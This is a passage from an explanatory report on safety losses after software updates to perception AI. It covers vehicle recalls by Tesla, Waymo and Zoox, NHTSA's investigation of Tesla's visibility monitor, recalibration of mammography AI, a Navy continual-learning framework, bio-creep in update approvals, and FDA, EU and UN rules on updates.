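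Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic braking, restored earlier software, or both. Engineers reproduced the fault by Sunday evening and began sending out a corrected version on Monday morning. They could react this quickly partly because drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason. If an update had made the cars miss more pedestrians at night, most drivers would not have noticed until their car failed to detect one.

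### Waymo's cars and school buses

A 2025 recall by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, involved a failure closer to the kind of loss that the experiments measure. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release dated 20 August that changed how its system predicts what other road users intend to do. Some cars then stopped or slowed for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

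Waymo's system already had features to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, according to the company's explanation of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and moved. Waymo says this behaviour "only manifested" with the new release.

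This is a documented loss of safe behaviour after an update, but it cannot be confirmed as forgetting because Waymo does not say whether its engineers retrained the prediction model, replaced it or changed the code around it. The new predictions may even have been more accurate on average, and the older yielding features may have responded badly to them only in this situation. A test of perception alone could easily have missed the problem, because the cars had recognised the buses well enough to yield to them.

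Waymo identified the first known event through field monitoring on 22 September. The company began installing a fix on 5 November, 44 days later, and finished on 17 November. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car passed another stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The car had flagged its own uncertainty, much as a monitor should, but anyone who only counted illegal passes before and after the fix would have blamed this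 one on the new software. The board's account is preliminary, and it has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Recalls with no comparison between versions

In other recent recalls, companies describe errors in perception or prediction without saying whether an earlier version would have made them. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. One of its cars had driven into the scene of an active fire in June. The recall covers software installed since 23 April 2026, so an April update might have caused the problem, but Zoox left the field for the cause blank and does not say whether earlier versions handled smoke better.

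The production dates in a recall do not always show when a problem began. In April and May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles with production dates back to March 2022. Waymo included them because they could drive on freeways without a driver. Waymo says that in May the cars failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It does not link the May events to any update.

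Zoox found 62 cases in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily near intersections. The causes it gave in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) included mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. An earlier Zoox recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), concerned an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what another vehicle would do. A monitor that relied on the prediction's confidence would probably have raised no alarm. Neither report compares the faulty software with an earlier version.

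A software update was the remedy in a recall of 24,214 Rivian vehicles. According to NHTSA (2025), software older than version 2025.18.30 might fail to identify the vehicle ahead. A faulty update caused a recall of 218,868 Teslas in 2026 (NewsGhana, *Tesla Recalls 218,000 Vehicles Over Rearview Camera Delay*), but the fault delayed the reversing camera's picture and did not involve a perception model.

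### A deployed monitor under investigation

Tesla's cars also have a monitor that NHTSA has been investigating since 2024. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its cameras and radar with cameras alone. It added software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect the poor visibility, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. These are missed failures in monitoring terms. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, in which FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

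NHTSA did not find that an update had made the monitor worse. Tesla began developing an improved version in June 2024 and later estimated that this version might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been using it. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the improvement or which cars had it.

NHTSA asked for much of the missing information in a letter to Tesla in July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla's internal documents frequently use the word "regressions" as a measure of performance in connection with this monitor, and NHTSA asked how the company defines it and whether it has compared versions. The agency also asked for:

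- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed failures for two updates to the monitor
- whether Tesla changed the alarm thresholds because of a new way of processing camera signals
- whether updates meant to reduce false braking since April 2023 had made the system miss more real hazards
- why Tesla changed an alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime

The second request addresses a mismatch between the monitor and its model, since new image processing could shift the monitor's scores on the same road. The last covers a loss that no test of the model or the monitor would detect, because drivers could notice fewer alarms even if the monitor raised every one correctly. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond and can ask NHTSA to keep the answers confidential.

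### Why outsiders can seldom identify forgetting

No public record appears to attribute an accident to catastrophic forgetting, but this is only weak evidence that forgetting has never caused one. To show that forgetting caused a crash, an investigator would have to run the previous version of the model on the sensor data from the crash and find that it handled the situation correctly. The investigator would then have to rule out changes in code, sensors and thresholds, as well as the ordinary variation between training runs that Yan and colleagues measured. Usually only the manufacturer has the old weights and the recordings.

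Outsiders may not know which software version a deployed system was running when an accident happened. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes an October 2026 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Investigators had not independently confirmed this, and the police had not released the car's model or software version.

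Manufacturers' own records can also have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Crash statistics are also too coarse to reveal most losses. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles on each version, and a certain kind of crash happens once per million miles with the old version. If the update raises the risk by a fifth, the expected number of crashes rises from 10 to 12, but the count typically varies by about 3 by chance.

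### Medical imaging after an equipment upgrade

Medical researchers can check an AI tool more thoroughly, because they eventually learn which patients had the disease. De Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, tested a commercial tool on mammograms from a UK screening programme. After a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment, the share of women the tool would have called back for further tests roughly tripled, although the tool had not changed. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software. With those thresholds, the tool would have called back 277 of the 303 women whose cancers the screening programme had found.

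Google's mammography system needed a similar correction. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of version 1.2 on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, compared with 95.2% for the human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the system's threshold needed recalibrating.

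In both studies the alarm threshold went out of date because the images changed. So even a hospital that never updates its AI tool has to recheck the tool whenever it upgrades a scanner. Neither study compared two versions of the model, so neither measured forgetting.

### The US Navy's framework for deck tracking

The US Navy wants to automate deck tracking on aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, propose a framework for retraining such a vision system safely while it is in use. It has five main parts:

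- An ensemble of small classifiers, each trained on different data, labels every image. Each classifier also supplies trust scores, such as the gap between its two highest class probabilities.
- A manager, which is another network, weighs the classifiers' answers by their trust scores. If it trusts none of them enough, it requests retraining.
- A model of the environment generates images that the system is likely to encounter, so that a predictor can estimate when performance will fall short of the requirements.
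- A performance monitor compares the trust scores with the requirements and runs a stored test set to look for forgetting. It can notify a person, start retraining or shut the system down.
- A retraining component updates the classifiers and their training data, using images from the live camera.

Every classifier in the framework has a stable set of weights, which is in service, and a second set that keeps learning. The second set replaces the stable one only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the stable set either fails them or, if the operators have enabled this option, performs worse. The operators can also require human approval. The framework compares the two sets on overall performance, so an update could still fail on individual cases that the stable set handled correctly.

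The tests used small images of handwritten digits rotated by various angles, not images of ships. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees got every test image right at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% right at 90 to 120 degrees. An autoencoder trained on the same range rebuilt digits less accurately the further they were rotated. If it had rejected everything beyond 10 degrees, it would have rejected images that the classifier classified correctly. Guérin and colleagues found the same mismatch between novelty and failure.

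To test retraining, the researchers trained the system on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees and then kept increasing the angle. When the angle rose by 10 degrees per step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second test, which they describe as slower, retraining kept accuracy higher well beyond the original angles if the system replaced old training data quickly. But its steps ranged from 5 to 20 degrees, so it is unclear how the change was slower. Each result is an average of only three runs.

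In the second test, low confidence triggered the monitor's alarm when the system either did not retrain or replaced its data slowly. Retraining on live images that the system has labelled confidently can also reinforce its mistakes, as in test-time adaptation.

Goodman and colleagues do not report testing whether the retrained classifiers still recognised digits at the original angles, so they give no results on forgetting. They also leave prediction and certification to future work.

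### How a series of approved updates can drift downwards

As with the clean regression tests described earlier, comparing each update only with the version it replaces can hide a slow decline. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians at night, and the developer approves any update that loses no more than one percentage point. If ten updates each lose half a point, all ten pass, but the last version finds only 85%, so it misses 15 pedestrians in 100 instead of 10. If the developer had compared each update with the original version, the third would have failed the same one-point limit, at 88.5%.

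Statisticians call this kind of decline bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng and colleagues simulated different rules for approving updates to medical AI. Bio-creep occurred regularly under rules that did not limit the rate of wrong approvals. Two rules that limited this rate controlled bio-creep without making beneficial updates much harder to approve.

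The 5% limit on the chance of error has to cover the whole series of updates, just as it has to cover every candidate when a developer tests several on the same images. Developers rarely know how many updates will follow, so they cannot divide the 5% equally among them. They can instead allow a 2.5% chance of error for the first update, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Later tests then need more and more data.

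Comparing a new version with the original can reveal a decline even when the loss from each update was too small to detect. Suppose that two consecutive versions disagree on 3% of night images, and that the new one is half a percentage point worse. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would need about 7,400 labelled images to have an 80% chance of detecting this loss. If the tenth version and the original disagree on 10% of images, and the total loss is five points, the same test would need only about 240.

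*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier guarantees hold only if all the data over the entire period are independent and come from one distribution. The paper seeks approval rules that limit errors even when the data shift. If a detector's score falls from one winter to the next, the cause may be harder images rather than the update. The developer can check by running the original version on the new images as well.

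### How the rules treat updates

For a long time, makers of medical AI could not change an algorithm once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to approve updates in advance. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* explains that the manufacturer would submit one document describing the types of change it planned and another describing how it would keep the device safe and effective.

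In 2022, Congress gave this approach a legal basis under the name "predetermined change control plan". Once the FDA has authorised such a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that manufacturers plan to assess each change by comparing the modified device with the version before any modifications.

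The reference in that comparison is the version the FDA originally authorised, which may no longer be in use. This helps against bio-creep, but it can miss a loss of earlier gains. If the original version finds 90% of cancers, the first update 94% and the second 91%, the second update passes a comparison with the original even though its detection rate is three percentage points lower than the first update's. The 2022 law also prevents drift from passing between products. A company that seeks clearance by showing that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the originally authorised version of that device, not one changed under a plan.

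The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes the provider specified in advance and documented do not count as substantial. Providers of such systems must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

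None of these provisions explicitly requires comparing an updated system with the version already in use. The updated system must meet the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy, but it could perform worse than the old version and still comply. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle-approval law.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for vehicles in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU. A manufacturer must have a management system that records software versions and assesses whether an update affects the vehicle's approval or the systems needed to operate it safely. If an over-the-air update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A detector that installs correctly but then misses more pedestrians would not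 trigger this requirement. The regulation also does not require the manufacturer to compare the two versions' driving or perception case by case.

The United States does not apply this regulation. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and can release updates without NHTSA's approval, so the agency usually examines a harmful update only after it has reached the road, as it did with Tesla's in 2021 and Waymo's in 2025.
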